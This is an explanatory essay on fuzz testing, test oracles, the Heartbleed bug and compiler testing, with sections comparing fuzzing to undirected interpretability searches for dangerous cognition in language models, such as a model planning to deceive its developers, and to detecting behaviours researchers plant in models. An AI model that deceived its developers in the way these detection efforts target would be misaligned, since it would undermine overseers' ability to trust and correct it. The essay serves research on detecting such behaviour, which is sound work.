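# Fuzzing, specification-based testing and the search of AI model internals

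## How fuzzing finds bugs, and what searching a model's internals has in common with it

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, is a way of finding faults in software by running a program on very many random or altered inputs and watching for signs that something has gone wrong. In specification-based testing, the older practice, the tester uses a statement of what the program should do to choose inputs and work out the expected results, then checks whether the program produces those results. Fuzzing began as a student project in 1988 and is now routine in the software industry, alongside specification-based testing.

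Researchers who study the internals of neural networks face a similar choice. They can look for a danger they have already named, such as signs that a language model is planning to deceive its developers, or they can search the network's computations without naming a target first. Fuzzing looks like a precedent for the open-ended search because it found kinds of bugs that nobody had listed. The strength of this precedent depends on how fuzzing works, and above all on how the person running it knows that a run has gone wrong.

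### Line noise and 88 Unix utilities

One stormy night in the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, logged in from home to the Unix system in his office. According to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter he co-wrote, the storm put noise on the phone line, and because his modem had no error correction, garbage characters kept appearing in what he typed. Users of such modems were familiar with this problem, but Miller was surprised that the garbage crashed programs, including text editors and other everyday tools. He offered the puzzle to his graduate class as a project, and one of the three teams that tried it succeeded.

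Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) describe the resulting experiment in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, which a journal published in 1990. Their program, fuzz, generates a stream of random characters. For ordinary utilities they used twelve kinds of stream: four mixes of characters (with or without control characters, with or without the zero byte) at three lengths, from 1,000 to 100,000 bytes. A second program imitated a terminal so that they could also feed the stream to interactive programs such as editors. A script ran every utility on every kind of stream, then looked for a core file, the dump of memory that Unix writes when a program crashes. If there was one, the script saved that file and the input.

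Each test had one of three outcomes. A crash meant that the program had ended abnormally and left a core file. A hang meant that it appeared to loop for ever; the team typically waited another five minutes before giving up on it. Everything else counted as "succeed", which meant only that the program had ended normally, whether or not its output was right. UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, Miller's own page on the project, points out that a program can pass by quietly exiting without responding sensibly to the input. The textbook chapter gives the example of a Java compiler that would pass even if it printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin instead of producing working code.

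The team tested 88 utilities on seven versions of Unix, though they tried only one program on one of the seven. On each of the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities tested crashed or hung. The utilities that failed included vi and emacs, the most popular screen editors of the day. The lowest failure rate was on AIX 1.1, an IBM release that had gone through commercial product testing. Even there, 12 of the 49 utilities the team tested failed, or 24.5%. Miller and colleagues concluded that their method finds errors that traditional testing does not easily find. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one system, especially the one with the lowest failure rate. Still, it is hard to see how a quarter of the utilities could have failed if the commercial tests had been good at catching this kind of bug.

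One bug of this kind crashed csh, a widely used command shell, on one of the systems when it was given the string `!o%8f`. In csh, an exclamation mark repeats the last command that began with the characters after it. No earlier command began with `o%8f`, so csh passed an error message containing those characters to printf, the standard printing function. But printf treats a percent sign as a formatting instruction, and `%8f` tells it to print a number eight characters wide. csh had not supplied a number, and it crashed. The team then wrote a variant by hand, `!o%888888888f`, which made csh print hundreds of millions of spaces and hung most versions of it. The history feature, the error message and the printing function each did roughly what their designers intended. Someone writing test cases from the csh manual would have had little reason to put a percent sign after an exclamation mark.

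Most of the other causes were more ordinary. Loops wrote past the end of an array because the programmer had never checked its size. Some programs used gets, an input function that cannot limit how much it reads. The Internet worm, which spread in the same season as the tests, had entered computers partly through gets, so testing with random characters had found a potential security hole that nobody was looking for.

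The authors wrote that their goal was "to complement, not replace, existing test procedures". They left strong claims of correctness to formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and said they could not even estimate how many bugs remained in a program after they had fuzzed it.

Reviewers disliked the paper at first, partly because it lacked equations, and one suggested that Miller consider leaving computer science. But the results held up well. In *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) repeated the tests on nine systems and found failure rates from 6% for the free GNU utilities to 43% for the worst commercial system. About 40% of the bugs reported in 1990 were still there, exactly the same, although people had downloaded the tools and bug lists more than 2,000 times. In their 2006 study of Apple's Mac OS X, Miller, Cooksey and Moore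 describe an intervening study of Windows in which random but valid mouse and keyboard events crashed or hung at least 45% of the programs. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021) returned to the original method after three decades and found that 9 of 74 utilities failed on Linux, 12 of 76 on macOS and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD. They still recommended fuzzing as an addition to other testing.

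### Test oracles

Miller and his students did not need expected outputs because they could tell a bad run from an acceptable one with very little effort. Testers call any procedure for making this distinction, automatic or human, a test oracle.

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey that draws on 694 publications, Barr, Harman and colleagues formally define a test oracle. They treat a test as a sequence of stimuli and responses. A stimulus is anything that can change what the system does, such as typed input or a configuration setting. A response is anything an observer can measure, such as printed output, running time or heat. A test oracle is a partial function that maps these sequences to true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if it is not. The function is partial because it may be undefined for some tests. Barr and colleagues also allow for a probabilistic oracle,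 which returns a number between 0 and 1, for cases where a true-or-false answer is impractical or impossible to get.

The survey sorts oracles by where the verdict comes from. A specified oracle relies on a statement of intended behaviour, such as a formal model of the whole system or a single assertion inside the code ("at this point the balance is not negative"). Specified oracles account for 317 of the 694 publications, the largest share. Their practical weakness is that many programs have no specification, and existing specifications soon fall out of date.

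A derived oracle checks a program's output against other evidence: an earlier version of the program, an independently written program for the same job, or another run of the same program. Suppose a program computes the exponential function. A tester may not know the value of e^0.3, but e^0.3 times e^−0.3 must equal 1. The tester can therefore run the program on 0.3 and −0.3, multiply the results, and reject the program if the product differs from 1 by more than rounding error.

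An implicit oracle detects things that are faults in almost any program, such as crashes, so it needs no specification or knowledge of what the program is for. Barr and colleagues explain that fuzzing and implicit oracles suit each other because "it should not crash" usually holds for every input, whereas an explicit specification tends to relate particular inputs to particular outputs. A tester can therefore generate a million strings without working out the expected result for each one.

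When none of these is available, a person has to judge whether the behaviour is correct. Barr and colleagues treat this human oracle as the last resort, mainly because of the effort it takes. Random testing adds to that effort, because people have to understand an input before they can judge the output, and an arbitrary string takes longer to understand than a realistic one.

Fuzzing does use a specification, but a very short one that fits nearly every program: it must not crash or hang. In 1990, the team didn't have to specify the causes of these failures in advance. They looked for crashes and hangs, which led them to unchecked arrays, misread percent signs and an error handler stuck in a loop.

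### False alarms and misses

An oracle can be wrong in two ways. Barr and colleagues define both by comparison with an imaginary oracle, the ground truth, that always gives the right answer. If an oracle rejects behaviour that the ground truth would accept, it has raised a false alarm. If it accepts behaviour that the ground truth would reject, it has missed a fault. (They call an oracle without misses "sound" and one without false alarms "complete", but other authors use those words differently.)

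In their 2020 tests, Miller and colleagues counted a program as hung if it was still running after 300 seconds and wasn't waiting for more input. One random stream made the desk calculator dc take a square root involving 759,375 digits after the decimal point. It exceeded the limit and was recorded as a hang, but later tests showed that it finishes after six hours. If "hang" means looping forever, this is a false alarm, although a user who had waited for hours might still call it a hang.

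If dc had instead immediately returned 5 as the square root of 16 and exited normally, the test would have missed the bug and recorded a success.

A tester can avoid the false alarm by raising the limit to seven hours, but then every real hang takes 84 times as long to detect. No time limit would catch the wrong answer. That requires a different oracle, such as one that squares the output and compares the result with the input. This oracle would reject the 5, but it can check only dc's square roots.

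Crashes can also be false alarms. Unix leaves a core file both when a program crashes and when it deliberately aborts itself, so in 1995 Miller and colleagues examined every reported crash and discarded the deliberate aborts. Barr and colleagues add that a crash may be what the user wants from some systems, such as those designed to find crashes. These exceptions were rare enough for a few people to sort out by hand. The method would have been far less attractive if most core files had been harmless, no matter how many real bugs were among them.

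### What there is to search inside a network

A language model has no source code like that of csh, which a programmer could read to find the faulty line. Its developers design a training process, which sets the network's internal parameters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases the developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work them out.

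A search of a model's internals works with activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A language model turns text into activations, transforms them through many layers, and produces its output from the final ones. Researchers with access to the model can record activations and change them partway through the computation.

A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to something describable, such as the text being in French. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list.

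A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change what the model does. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) computed theirs by comparing models before and after finetuning (additional training) on a narrow subject. They took the difference between the activations on the first few tokens (word pieces) of random text, then added that difference back in to steer the model. The differences revealed what the finetuning had been about.

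Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two broad kinds of search of a network's internals. In a hypothesis-driven search, the researcher starts with a concept, such as deception, and looks for the part of the network that corresponds to it. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from examples with and without the concept. In an undirected search, the researcher starts with the network, breaks it into parts and tries to work out what each part does. The work by Minder and colleagues is closer to an undirected search, since nobody has to guess the subject of the finetuning before taking the difference.

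Sharkey and colleagues argue that undirected work is necessary because networks and people often solve the same problem differently. One of their examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and a checklist of ways to add numbers would probably not have included it.

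### The argument from fuzzing

Stated as an argument, the case for applying fuzzing's lesson to neural networks has three premises:

1. A specification, or a list of suspected dangers, covers only the faults that its authors foresaw.
2. A search that does not start from the list can reach faults that are not on it.
3. Reaching a fault is not enough. Something must also mark it as a fault, without anyone having described that particular fault beforehand.

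If all three hold and a suitable oracle exists, an undirected search of a model's internals could find dangerous cognition that nobody had thought to look for. "Dangerous cognition" here means internal processing that would lead a model to cause serious harm, such as planning to deceive its developers. People disagree about exactly what counts, which is one reason it is harder to detect than a core file.

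People who test AI models readily accept the point about foresight. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, write that standard evaluations test only what their designers had in mind, and so miss unexpected changes between versions of a model. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* likewise says that an evaluation exposes only what its designers are looking for and know how to measure. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) goes further, treating the concepts of deception, power-seeking and even goals and beliefs as hypotheses about how to divide up a model's internal workings. It describes these concepts as indispensable but says they may not cover everything in the model.

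These are reasons to do a certain kind of research, but none of them is evidence as the AIX result was. The premise is also weaker than it sounds, because a broadly worded entry on a list can cover mechanisms that nobody imagined when writing it, just as "must not crash" covered the percent sign in csh. Similarly, a developer can test for deceptive behaviour of any sort without foreseeing how the model would produce it. Such a list leaves out harm whose outward signs nobody has thought of, and harm that has not yet shown any.

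The csh bug is good evidence that a search without a list of faults can find unlisted ones, at least in software. But random input may rarely get past a program's first checks. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* gives the example of a database whose queries begin with a keyword such as "select". If every byte is random, the input starts with those six letters about once in 281 trillion attempts, so nearly all the testing goes into the code that rejects malformed input. When the Wisconsin group tested window-based programs in 1995, they got deeper into the software and found more bugs as they made the random input more like real mouse and keyboard events. To do this, they had to decide what a real event looks like. A researcher who disturbs a network's activations must similarly decide which layer to disturb, how strongly, and what text to give the model. Every search relies on some assumptions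 about where the faults might be, though an undirected search relies on fewer.

The analogy is weakest when it comes to recognizing failures, because a network has no built-in event that marks a failure the way a core file marks a crash. If a researcher adds a random vector to a model's activations, the model will usually go on producing text, which may be gibberish, fluent but a little odd, or the same as before. The 1990 rules would count nearly all these runs as "succeed", because they didn't consider whether the output was correct.

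*Xeno-Interpretability* proposes that researchers identify stable structures inside a model, trace their effects, compare them across models and intervene on them, all before anyone fully understands what the structures mean. This resembles acting on a crash's core file before finding the bug. But the structures a model uses for grammar are presumably also stable and have large effects. These tests pick out what is important to the model's behaviour, and most of that will be harmless. In undirected interpretability generally, a researcher can likewise describe a component correctly, and validate the description, without learning whether the component is a cause for concern.

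What would be needed is a symptom that dangerous cognition tends to produce and ordinary processing seldom does, and that a script or a person can check for without knowing what the danger is. Whether any existing method supplies one is an empirical matter. Four questions help in comparing methods, whether they apply to software or to networks:

- What generates the candidates?
- What guides the search from one candidate to the next?
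- What recognises a finding?
- What confirms it?

In the 1990 study, a random number generator produced the candidates. Nothing guided the search, since no stream depended on the previous one's result. Later fuzzers track coverage, the parts of the code that the tests have exercised, and build on inputs that reach new parts. A core file or an apparently endless loop counted as a finding in the 1990 study. Later tools added sanitizers, checks inserted by the compiler that stop a program when it does something forbidden, such as reading outside its memory.

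Confirming a bug took two steps. First, anyone with the same version of the program could use the saved input, called a reproducer, to try to make the failure happen again. Then, where the team had the source code, they traced most of the failures to particular mistakes in it, which settled whether the bugs were real. Researchers can also easily rerun a language model on a saved input and a saved vector. But they can't trace strange behavior to a line of code, so they may still disagree about what they have found, even when the result repeats perfectly.

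## Heartbleed: a serious bug that did not crash the program

The Wisconsin tests could only find bugs that made a program crash or hang, and many serious bugs do neither. The best known of these is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. It first appeared in version 1.0.1 in March 2012 and became public on 7 April 2014. In between, anyone who knew about it could have read pieces of a server's memory over the Internet while the server kept working normally.

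Heartbleed took only a few lines of code to fix, but the damage was large. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) lists Google, Yahoo, Wikipedia and the US Postal Service among the affected sites. It also describes a break-in at an American hospital company that began with Heartbleed and affected an estimated 4.5 million patients.

### A length that nobody checked

OpenSSL implements TLS, the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". A computer at one end of a TLS connection sometimes needs to check that the computer at the other end is still there. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) describes a way to do this. One side sends a heartbeat request containing arbitrary data, and the other sends back an exact copy of that data.

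A request has four parts: one byte for the type of message, two bytes stating the length of the data, the data itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. If the data is the word "bird", the stated length is 4, the message takes up at least 1 + 2 + 4 + 16 = 23 bytes, and the server returns "bird".

Suppose an attacker sends the same 23 bytes but states a length of 500. The faulty versions of OpenSSL used the stated length without checking it. They set aside room for a 500-byte answer and copied 500 bytes into it, starting at the "b" of "bird". The first 20 bytes were the word and its padding. The other 480 were whatever came next in the server's memory. Because the length field has two bytes, an attacker could state any length up to 65,535, which is why the advisory from OpenSSL (2014) warned that the bug could reveal up to 64k of memory. According to Matthew Green's *Attack of the Week: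 OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014), that memory could include passwords and the private keys the server uses to prove its identity.

The standard, by Robin Seggelmann and his co-authors, already required the receiver to silently discard a message whose stated length is too large. Henson's repair, *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (2014), adds the missing check, which discards the message if 1 + 2 + the stated length + 16 is more than the number of bytes received. In the example, 519 is more than 23, so the server sends nothing. A comment beside the new line cites the section of the standard that contains the rule. Seggelmann, the standard's first author, had also accidentally introduced the bug into OpenSSL, according to *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014).

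The specification already contained a rule that would have prevented Heartbleed, but the program broke that rule for two years without anyone noticing.

### Why ordinary tests missed it

Wheeler puts much of the blame on what he calls mostly-positive testing, in which developers mainly check that correct input gives correct output. OpenSSL would pass a test of this kind that sends "bird" with a length of 4 and checks that "bird" comes back. Developers have good reason to write such tests first, because users complain when correct input fails and few ever try incorrect input.

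Interoperability testing, which connects different implementations of the same standard to see whether they work together, has a similar gap. Each implementation is written to follow the standard, so it is unlikely to send a false length.

Wheeler argues that even 100% branch coverage, where tests run every branch in the code in both directions, would not have been enough to find Heartbleed. The faulty function had a branch for requests, and a request that stated its length correctly was enough to exercise it. The repair added a branch for messages whose stated length is too large. A coverage tool would have shown that no test reached this new branch, but it could not have shown that the branch was missing before the repair, because it only checks whether existing code has run.

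Wheeler is also doubtful about program mutation testing, in which developers deliberately make small changes to a program to see whether their tests detect them. The vulnerable code had no length check to change.

He does think that thorough negative testing, which uses inputs the program ought to reject, would have found Heartbleed immediately. The tester would go through the standard field by field and try values that are too small, too large or zero. If the heartbeat length is invalid, the server should not answer. This is also specification-based testing, so Heartbleed is better evidence that people don't test everything their specification requires than that specifications leave such faults out.

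### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

Fuzzing is one way to produce bad inputs without deciding on each of them. American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, a fuzzer by the security researcher Michal Zalewski, made coverage-guided fuzzing popular. Unlike the Wisconsin program, it uses the results of earlier runs to choose new inputs, in a loop:

1. Take an input from a queue. At the start, the queue holds only the sample files that the user has supplied.
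2. Change the input a little. AFL first works through systematic changes, such as flipping bits, adding or subtracting small numbers and inserting values that often cause trouble. Later it combines random changes and splices inputs together.
3. Run the program on the changed input. Extra instructions, which AFL adds when the program is compiled, record the branches that the run takes.
4. If the run does something new, put the changed input in the queue. If not, throw it away.
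5. If the program crashes, save the input as a finding.

*Technical Details*, a description of the original AFL kept by its successor project, AFL++, explains that the fuzzer decides whether a run is new by recording the steps between pairs of points in the code. If one run passes through points A, B, C, D and E, and another through A, B, D, C and E, both visit the same five points. But the second contains the steps from B to D, from D to C and from C to E, which the first does not, so AFL keeps it. AFL also counts roughly how often each step occurs, so it treats a run as new if a block of code runs twice instead of once, but not if a loop goes from 47 rounds to 48.

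AFL needs no information about what the input means. A change that gets the program one step further becomes the starting point for more changes, so small gains accumulate. *Technical Details* compares AFL with blind fuzzing on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of edits to files, starting from a dummy text file. Over a comparable number of runs, blind fuzzing reached 265 distinct steps in the code, while AFL reached 2,597. Wheeler (2015), *Heartbleed found with american fuzzy lop (afl) and Address Sanitizer (ASan)*, describes an experiment in which AFL started with a file containing only the word "hello" and eventually produced valid JPEG images.

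These results are better evidence for the loop as a whole than for each of its parts. AFL's documentation describes the tool as a collection of hacks, and *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, by Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, noted that many of AFL's design choices had not been tested, even though researchers and companies had widely adopted the tool.

Full coverage would not have exposed Heartbleed, but AFL uses coverage to choose where to search next, and it keeps altering inputs after they have reached a piece of code. Coverage can therefore help the fuzzer reach the heartbeat function. It gives little help from there, because a request with a false length takes largely the same branches as one with a correct length, so the fuzzer needs a separate check to detect the harm.

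### Turning an overrun into a crash

Reading past the end of a piece of memory, called an over-read, often has no visible effect because the computer returns whatever is there. Writing past the end is more likely to cause a crash, because it can destroy data that the program needs later. Heartbleed was an over-read, and most fuzzers looked for crashes. Wheeler gives this as the main reason that fuzzers failed to find it.

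AddressSanitizer, a tool that Google engineers built into the compiler, detects such reads. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes the tool's two main parts. The first replaces the functions that programs use to obtain and release memory. When a program obtains a block, AddressSanitizer places a strip of forbidden memory, called a redzone, on each side of it. When the program releases the block, AddressSanitizer marks it as forbidden and delays its reuse.

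The second part adds a check before the program's reads and writes. AddressSanitizer keeps a separate table, the shadow memory, with one byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory. A shadow byte of 0 means the program may use all eight bytes, a value k from 1 to 7 means it may use only the first k, and a negative value means it may use none.

Suppose a program asks for 13 bytes, numbered 0 to 12. The first shadow byte is 0 because the program may use all of bytes 0 to 7. The second is 5 because the program may use only the first five bytes of the next group, bytes 8 to 12. AddressSanitizer allows the program to read byte 12, the fifth in its group. If the program tries to read byte 13, the sixth, AddressSanitizer stops it because 6 is greater than 5, and reports where the read happened.

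Like a crash, AddressSanitizer is an implicit oracle, because hardly any program has a good reason to read memory outside the blocks it has allocated. Someone had to think of this rule and find an efficient way to enforce it, but they didn't need to know about heartbeats or even TLS.

The rule also produces very few false alarms. Serebryany and colleagues say that AddressSanitizer has none, after they fixed several kinds that they had found. In one, the compiler had merged two small reads into a larger one that touched a byte beyond the end of a block. In another, low-level code read outside its blocks on purpose, so the team added a way for programmers to exempt such functions. The entire Chromium browser needed only one exemption.

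A bigger problem is that AddressSanitizer can miss invalid reads. If a program has one block of 100 bytes and another of 1,000, a read at position 500 of the first may jump over the redzone and land inside the second. AddressSanitizer will then report nothing, because that memory is in legitimate use. Heartbleed was easier to catch because it copied one continuous stretch of memory, so it couldn't read past the end of a block without crossing the redzone.

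This checking made programs 73% slower on average in the team's tests, which is too slow for many busy servers but acceptable for a testing tool. Valgrind, an older program that can also detect over-reads, slows programs down about twentyfold, a serious drawback when running millions of inputs.

### Six hours with OpenSSL 1.0.1f

Wheeler wrote in 2014 that fuzzing with a tool like AddressSanitizer could have found Heartbleed. Hanno Böck, a German journalist and security researcher, tested this claim. In *How Heartbleed could've been found* (Böck, 2015), published exactly a year after the bug became public, he describes trying to find it while relying as little as possible on what he already knew about it.

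At the time, AFL could only feed files to a program, but Heartbleed was in code that handles network messages. Böck therefore wrote a small program in which two copies of OpenSSL, a client and a server, exchange messages without a network. They perform a handshake, which opens a TLS connection, and the program saves each message as a file. It can also replace any message with a file the user supplies. Böck gave AFL the first handshake message, an ordinary one with no heartbeat in it, and let it alter the message.

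He compiled OpenSSL 1.0.1f, the last vulnerable release, with AFL's instrumentation and AddressSanitizer, and used a very short encryption key to save time. AFL recorded its first crash about six hours later. AddressSanitizer reported a read of 32,768 bytes that ran past the end of a 17,736-byte region and traced it to the function `tls1_process_heartbeat`.

The numbering of TLS messages suggests a short route by which AFL could get from a handshake message to a heartbeat. The first byte gives the message type, which is 22 for a handshake and 24 for a heartbeat, so AFL can change one into the other by adding 2, one of its routine changes. The heartbeat function then checks for a 1, meaning "request". The original message already has a 1 in that place, marking it as the client's opening message. The next two bytes were part of that message's length, and both are zero if it is shorter than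 256 bytes. The heartbeat function reads them as the length of the data. Flipping the highest bit makes that length 32,768, exactly the size of the read in the report.

This is a reconstruction, and the run may have gone differently, but it shows how coverage can help. The first change reaches new code, so AFL would keep the result and change it further. The second change would have been useless on its own. The route also involves some luck, since the search might have taken much longer if the protocol had used different numbers. In 2014 Wheeler expected that a fuzzer of this type would probably find Heartbleed only if its starting files included a heartbeat message, which turned out to be too pessimistic.

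Under the standard, neither side should send a heartbeat request during a handshake, so a tester who followed the normal order of messages would not have sent one then. AFL generated its inputs without any information about that order.

Without AddressSanitizer, the same search would probably have missed the bug. AFL could have produced the same packet, but the server would normally have copied 32,768 bytes and carried on. AFL would then have treated the run as ordinary and kept the packet only if it reached a new step in the code. Böck did not report a comparison run without the sanitizer, and an over-read can crash a program if it reaches memory that the operating system has not made available, but he and Wheeler agree that Heartbleed did not normally cause a crash. Wheeler also reports a test from the US standards institute NIST that is consistent with this. With AddressSanitizer in place,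 a legitimate heartbeat request caused no trouble, while a malicious one stopped the program at once.

OpenSSL was holding the incoming message in the 17,736-byte region, a buffer much larger than a short message needs. The "bird" request with a stated length of 500 would probably have read leftovers from inside that buffer. In that case AddressSanitizer would have reported nothing, because the program was allowed to use the whole buffer. A negative test based on the standard would have caught the request, because the server should not have answered it.

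The bug was easy to confirm. AFL had saved the packet, so Böck could feed it to his program again, and AddressSanitizer's report led to the faulty line. The OpenSSL developers had already agreed that the line was wrong and had fixed it.

### Two companies got there first, by other routes

Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, discovered Heartbleed in 2014 by reading OpenSSL's source code line by line. None of the people who discovered the bug used coverage-guided fuzzing. The Register (2014) put the size of the code at 429,699 lines, and Mehta called the work laborious. He had a hunch about where to look but did not know what he would find. In an interview reproduced in *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug*, he explained that other bugs in encryption software had made him curious, including "goto fail", a fault in Apple's software that had come to light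 that February.

Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found the bug independently. *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* (Eronen, 2014), written for the Finnish cyber security centre that received their report, dates the discovery to the morning of 3 April, while the company was developing new features for its test tools. Codenomicon used a fuzzer very different from AFL. The company's engineers had programmed the structure of the protocol into it, so it could generate messages that were mostly correct but wrong in a few respects.

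They had also added Safeguard, a set of checks on the server's answers. Wheeler explains that Safeguard first measured the ratio of answer size to message size for valid messages, then looked for altered messages that drew unusually large answers. In the "bird" example, a valid request of 23 bytes gets 23 bytes back, a ratio of 1, while the altered request gets 519, a ratio of almost 23. When the ratio was high enough, Safeguard examined the answer for signs of leaked data, such as unusual strings.

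Antti Karjalainen, one of the engineers, told Business Insider that after adding support for heartbeats, he noticed something was wrong because one response was "unusually large" (*How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug*). He and a colleague wrote another test to confirm their suspicion, and the server sent back as much of its memory as they had requested. The next day another colleague found that Codenomicon's own server was leaking private keys.

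Specification and fuzzing both contributed to this success. The tool needed a description of heartbeat messages to generate them, but no one had to write a specific test for a false heartbeat length. Safeguard's comparison with normal answers is what Barr and colleagues call a derived oracle. It caught a fault that Safeguard's designers didn't know about, although they did know that leaked data was a symptom worth checking for. The original idea for Safeguard came from a quite different bug that let users skip a stage of authentication.

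Codenomicon's method needs only the server's answers, so a tester can also use it on a device whose code is unavailable. AddressSanitizer usually requires the source code, because someone has to recompile the program. The drawback of Codenomicon's method is the work of describing each protocol.

### The trouble with finding a bug you already know

Böck knew that OpenSSL 1.0.1f contained a serious over-read. Zalewski was wary of the result, although the fuzzer was his own. In Zalewski (2015), *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, a message to a security mailing list on the day that Böck published, he warned that people looking for a known bug can hardly avoid "subconsciously optimizing for the expected outcome". He suggested asking whether anyone would have thought of running the tool in this way, on this code, before the bug was known, and if so, why nobody had done it.

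Böck's experiment holds up fairly well, but some of his choices relied on hindsight. He chose the right library, a vulnerable version and the part that handles connections. He had fuzzed OpenSSL before, using its file inputs, and found only two problems, both of which another researcher had already found. At first he also switched off OpenSSL's own system for reusing memory, because reports about Heartbleed had blamed that system for hiding the bug. He later repeated the result with the default settings, so this choice turned out not to matter.

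There are also ordinary reasons why nobody had done it. AFL was barely known when Heartbleed became public. Böck remembered failing to make an earlier version work with AddressSanitizer, and he thought the AFL of early 2014 probably could not have found the bug in a straightforward way. His result therefore shows that AFL and AddressSanitizer together could find Heartbleed in 2015, but not that a sensible developer could easily have found it in 2012.

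Wheeler (2015), replying on the same list, accepted the criticism but distinguished Böck's method from narrower responses to Heartbleed. Some toolmakers had made changes that helped with little else. Coverity, for instance, changed its tool for finding faults in source code without running it. The tool now treated any number whose bytes the program had rearranged as untrusted, since numbers from a network often need this rearrangement. The changed tool found Heartbleed, but Wheeler expected the change to catch only a few very similar bugs. Böck's method of turning network messages into files and then running a fuzzer with a sanitizer was more general. Seth Arnold (2015), also on the list, doubted that turning messages into files would work for much more than the handshakes of a few protocols.

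Zalewski held to his view in a second message, calling Böck's result "an interesting anecdote". He also thought that Codenomicon's check on the answers looked a bit like a lucky coincidence, and that AddressSanitizer was a more reliable basis for finding such bugs. That seems slightly unfair to Codenomicon, which found Heartbleed without being told there was a bug to find. By Zalewski's own standard, its result is therefore the stronger evidence. The same standard counts against Wheeler's claim that thorough negative testing would have found the bug immediately, because although the claim is probably true, nobody seems to have done such testing in two years.

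The objection applies equally to research on neural networks. Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model and then find it knew at least that there was something to find, and what they planted may have influenced their choice of method.

A better answer to Zalewski is to run the tools on code whose bugs are not yet known. Serebryany and colleagues had already done this with AddressSanitizer, which found over 300 previously unknown bugs in Chromium. When Böck tried his setup on the latest OpenSSL code in 2015, it found nothing at first. But his later slides, *Fix all the bugs*, list bugs that AFL had found in OpenSSL, OpenSSH, GnuPG and many other widely used programs. Most of the bugs found by combining AFL with AddressSanitizer were over-reads of the same general type as Heartbleed.

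Not all of these over-reads were dangerous. Böck said that such an over-read is "sometimes" a security hole, and he advised developers to fix the bug rather than argue about it. AddressSanitizer can show that a program read memory it should not have, but it does not show whether that memory held a private key or a few zeros. This matters little for software, because a developer can usually fix the line in either case.

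## Compilers and databases: recognising wrong answers without a full specification

The version of the GCC compiler shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 mistranslated a function that only compared 1 with 255, so the compiled program gave 1 as the greater number. A wrong answer like this doesn't crash anything or break a memory rule, so neither the Wisconsin tests nor AddressSanitizer would have caught it.

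A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run. A database engine stores tables of data and answers queries about them. Both can receive an endless variety of inputs, and nobody can work out the right answers to millions of them by hand. Testers therefore use derived oracles, comparing answers from different systems or from one system on related inputs.

### One random program, several compilers

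The Ubuntu example comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They built Csmith, which writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its global variables. A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler has a bug. With three or more compilers, any that disagree with the majority are probably wrong. This method has been called differential testing since 1998.

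The comparison only works if the program has a single correct result, and many C programs don't. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, which leave the compiler free to do anything. Adding 1 to the largest possible integer is one of them. Some compilers treated `(x+1)>x` as always true, yet calculated the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer. The standard allows both. It also listed 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. If random programs relied on any of these, the compilers would often disagree without any of them being wrong, and the testers would get many false alarms.

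Avoiding this accounts for most of the complexity in Csmith's 40,000 lines of code. Suppose Csmith is about to write `p + func()`, where the function `func` might change `p`. The sum then depends on whether the compiler reads `p` before or after calling the function, and the standard allows either. Csmith tracks what each function may read or change, so it can spot the conflict, discard the call and try something else. It also puts risky arithmetic inside small functions that check for overflow, and it keeps array positions within bounds. Compilers can still differ in other ways, such as the size of an integer, so the team compared only compilers that made the same choices.

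Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. GCC's developers marked 25 of the bugs as highest priority, meaning they had to be fixed before a release.

The 11 compilers included CompCert, which has a mathematical proof that much of it translates correctly. Csmith found wrong translations in CompCert too, but the team traced them to parts that the proof did not cover. By early 2011, Csmith had tested the version then under development for about six years of processor time without finding a wrong translation. That is impressive evidence for formal specification, at least where writing the specification and the proof is feasible.

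Csmith makes random choices according to 80 probabilities, which the team tuned by hand until the programs "looked right". It does not use coverage to guide its search. When the researchers added 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own tests, line coverage of GCC rose only from 75.13% to 75.58%. They had expected a much larger increase and called this a negative result. Many of the bugs were presumably in code that the existing tests already ran, but were triggered by combinations of language features that those tests lacked.

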